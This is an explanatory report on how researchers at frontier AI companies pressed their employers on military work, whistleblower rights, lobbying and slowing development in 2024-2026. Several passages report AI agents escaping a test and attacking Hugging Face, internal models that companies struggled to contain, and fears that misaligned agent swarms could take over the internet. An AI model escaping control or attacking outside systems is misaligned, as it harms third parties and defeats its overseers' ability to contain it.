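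Liguori thinks petitions were never going to be enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The union had talked in May of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. A strike would disrupt Google's work in a way that a letter doesn't, but Liguori told Steinhorn that the staff weren't close to striking.

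Steinhorn expects the union ballot, which would cover about 1,200 people, to take place soon. Winning it might not give them a say over military work. DeepMind says a union can bargain over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company signs or which technologies its members build.

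## What have AI researchers won on safety and regulation?

Researchers at frontier AI companies have won more freedom to criticise their employers, and OpenAI's staff pushed the company to distance itself from a lobbying group that its president finances. Researchers' calls for slower AI development have had less effect. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies agreed publicly that the industry should slow down. But a serious accident at OpenAI probably did more to persuade them than their staff did, and the companies have since released more capable models.

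### Why companies listen to a few researchers

Suppose losing a leading researcher delays Anthropic's next model by a week, and the delay costs the company 5% of a week's sales. At its October sales rate of $81 billion a year, that is about $78 million. A potential loss of that size makes it less surprising that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

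These researchers can also move easily. Within a month in 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI.

The venture capital firm SignalFire found in a 2025 report on technology workers that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. This fits the idea that a reputation for caution helps with hiring, but Anthropic was also growing fast, and its shares were becoming very valuable. A source told Axios that Amodei worried about people joining for the money.

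Amodei tries to use recruits to influence rival companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, X, to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that the other companies almost always take more interest in X after a few recruits have done this. If so, these recruits avoid a common weakness of exit, because the company that loses them learns exactly why.

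The reasons recruits give may not be accurate, though. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the thezvi blog, that someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice to please the company, which could mislead the rival about how much that practice matters to recruits. Amodei also gives no examples of practices that spread this way.

Safety researchers probably have less bargaining power than the people who make models more capable. A company may fall behind if it loses someone who improves capabilities, but it may be able to release its next model sooner if it loses a safety researcher. So it matters whether the people building the models share the safety researchers' worries.

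### What people who left OpenAI achieved in 2024

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike both resigned in May. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. By August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

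In May OpenAI also set up its safety and security committee, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, who now chairs the committee, to its board. The resignations may have encouraged OpenAI to create the committee, but the new board had also promised to improve governance after the 2023 crisis, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignations had an effect.

The researchers' influence on OpenAI's exit terms is much clearer. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts that Kokotajlo was among those who refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't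 take their shares. No law had changed, and OpenAI had kept the terms until they became public, so the publicity almost certainly caused the concession. Anthropic dropped similar terms from its severance agreements that July.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other ways of reporting concerns had failed.

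California adopted part of this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees who see a serious danger and report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can deal with it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It is hard to say how much credit the signatories deserve, since SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained similar protections.

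SB 53 covers much less than the signatories wanted. It protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect warnings to the public. For both reasons, it probably wouldn't protect a researcher who trains models and posts his concerns on X. European Union whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but a company can take a serious risk without breaching that act.

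### OpenAI's president and his super PAC

Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. The network says it supports federal rules for AI, and it has fought politicians who want strict state ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, promised it $50 million and had paid half by the end of June 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

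Some OpenAI employees disliked this connection, and some also objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI announced that it didn't direct the group and that no outside political group represented its views. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said he was happy with this, and a colleague pointed out that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

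The statement left out that Lehane had given advice when the network was being set up. An executive at Build American AI, an affiliated group, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of its four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that OpenAI ever gave money. The executive may have counted Brockman's donation as OpenAI's, the same confusion the staff had complained about.

OpenAI also dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Employees had objected to the first bill only weeks earlier, so they probably contributed to the change, though OpenAI may also have concluded that the first bill was damaging its reputation. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed. Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act, which puts safety and reporting requirements on the largest developers, although it had spent millions opposing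 the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the act's authors.

Seven current employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores, who narrowly lost his primary. Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC. The donations still made news because Brockman's own researchers were funding opposition to his politics.

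By early October Brockman had abandoned plans to give another $25 million. International Business Times, relaying an Axios report, presented this as an example of the researchers' influence. The sum equals the unpaid half of the couple's promise and about a third of what the main super PAC had raised by June. If staff pressure was the reason, this was a much more expensive concession than the June statement. But Brockman may have had other reasons. Lehane had criticised the network's tactics in public, and in June Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind a set of fake X accounts. OpenAI's position on state laws had also moved away from that of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders are the network's other big donors.

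OpenAI's lobbying hasn't changed as much as its endorsements suggest. In September Bores criticised its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A few days later Altman promised to let independent evaluators into the company. Unlike a mandatory audit, a voluntary promise leaves OpenAI free to choose its evaluators and to back out.

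### How the calls for a slowdown grew

The leaders' agreement in September came after several months of warnings, some from staff and some from the leaders themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Staff of frontier AI companies publish the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman says developers may have to pace AI |
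| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for extreme caution |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk agree with him |

The July letter attracted 1,171 signatures at first, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the website that hosts it, and later more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was a large part of why so many people signed, since they didn't have to agree on when to slow down. One signatory from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier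 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Companies could therefore see where some of their rivals' leaders stood, unlike with the employees' letter about military work.

Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* (The Straits Times) reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the main points of Pachocki's post that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

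Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*. He objected to the race between AI companies more than to particular misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but expected companies to cut corners as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

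His posts on X had more than 125 million views. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, including Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and left in February. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time was different because important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at above 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He later added that he thought the risk from present models was low (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026).

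### Did staff change their leaders' minds?

Six people told The Irish Times (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026) that workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Staff at several companies had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and some had formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but it gives two other reasons for his change of mind. He says that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack, after which he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if it were as badly aligned, could take over the internet.

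These reasons are plausible because Amodei and Altman had both moved towards pacing before Coxon spoke. Amodei had signed the July letter. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Altman raised the idea on a podcast the day the letter came out, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. When he endorsed Amodei's essay, he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

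Staff seem to have had more influence on when and how the leaders spoke. Financial Express reported that Altman told Fortune it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". The 10% echoes Hubinger's estimate, and the deadline is the one in Coxon's post. In July Altman had talked more gently about giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Amodei gave his own essay the same title as the July letter and linked to the letter. Employees had evidently made it easier for their leaders to talk in public about human extinction, even if they hadn't persuaded the leaders of the danger.

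Treating staff and leaders as separate sides is also misleading. Pachocki, for example, is an OpenAI executive and a researcher who helped build its models. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he was already wondering in 2023 how to alert people to what was coming.

A less flattering explanation from critics is that pacing suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for restraint, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect rich companies from new competitors. This is a reasonable worry about the details of any rules, but it explains Amodei's position less well, because a slowdown would make it hard for Anthropic to pay its computing bills.

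### What the companies have actually slowed

OpenAI cut back most clearly. It paused some training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its skill at hacking. The accidents and the models' abilities explain these decisions better than the letters do. Still, by the end of November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

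None of this contradicts what the leaders promised. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman promised to do the same, while Musk replied only "Dario is right".

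Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, who are meant to have much the same access as employees. If they do, they could check whether the company follows its own safety rules during training, which outsiders normally can't see. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

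The second step is harder. Rival companies that agree to slow down together could break competition law, and two people told The Irish Times that AI companies feared this. Altman said in September that the leading companies might be close to an agreement to slow development, but the White House accord that six of them signed that month does not limit how fast they can develop AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

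On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

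Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't address the first of Amodei's two concerns. A company that uses an unreleased model to do AI research can still build the next one faster, and its agents could still escape, as OpenAI's did during testing. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A longer gap between releases is therefore weak evidence that a company has slowed down, since only insiders would know whether training had slowed too.

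### Shares, departures and automated research

Owning shares in their company gives researchers a financial reason to keep quiet about safety concerns. A researcher with $10 million of Anthropic shares she can't sell yet would lose almost nothing from a warning that nobody acts on. But if her warning slowed the company and its shares fell by 20%, she would lose $2 million, and so would each colleague with a similar holding. At Anthropic, this pressure should be strongest until about mid-May 2027, when the last limits on staff selling their shares are due to end.

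Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares begin to vest after six, so he had none to protect. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, which made him more credible. Few experienced researchers would give up so little by leaving. But having money in the bank can also make people braver. Someone who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, or to spend $428,000 on politics, as Cerón Uribe did.

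Departures can make a company less careful. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginal at OpenAI, and that which views count as reasonable there depends partly on what most people think. If 14 of 30 worried people leave, the remaining 16 find it harder to persuade anyone.

Resigning makes more sense for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable. His departure may have slowed Anthropic somewhat, but it took no one away from its safety teams. Hubinger may be more useful where he is, because he can keep arguing about the next model with the people building it. Public support from people like him also made Coxon's resignation harder to dismiss as one man's opinion.

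Researchers can exert this pressure because they are scarce, and automated research threatens that scarcity. On the day of Pachocki's post, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). An agent's workday may be worth less than a researcher's, so this doesn't mean that agents could replace three-quarters of the company's researchers. But if agents could make up four-fifths of the week that Anthropic would lose when a leading researcher left, the cost of losing her would fall from $78 million to about $16 million, and threatening to leave would give her correspondingly less influence.

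Some researchers told Axios that they already see their bargaining power running out. It may rise at first for the few who are best at directing AI agents, and fall sooner for everyone else. OpenAI wants to build what it calls a true automated AI researcher in less than two years, so staff who want a say in how companies use one have a good reason to ask for it now. A law or contract they win this year would still bind the company after it no longer needs them, whereas a promise in an essay might not.
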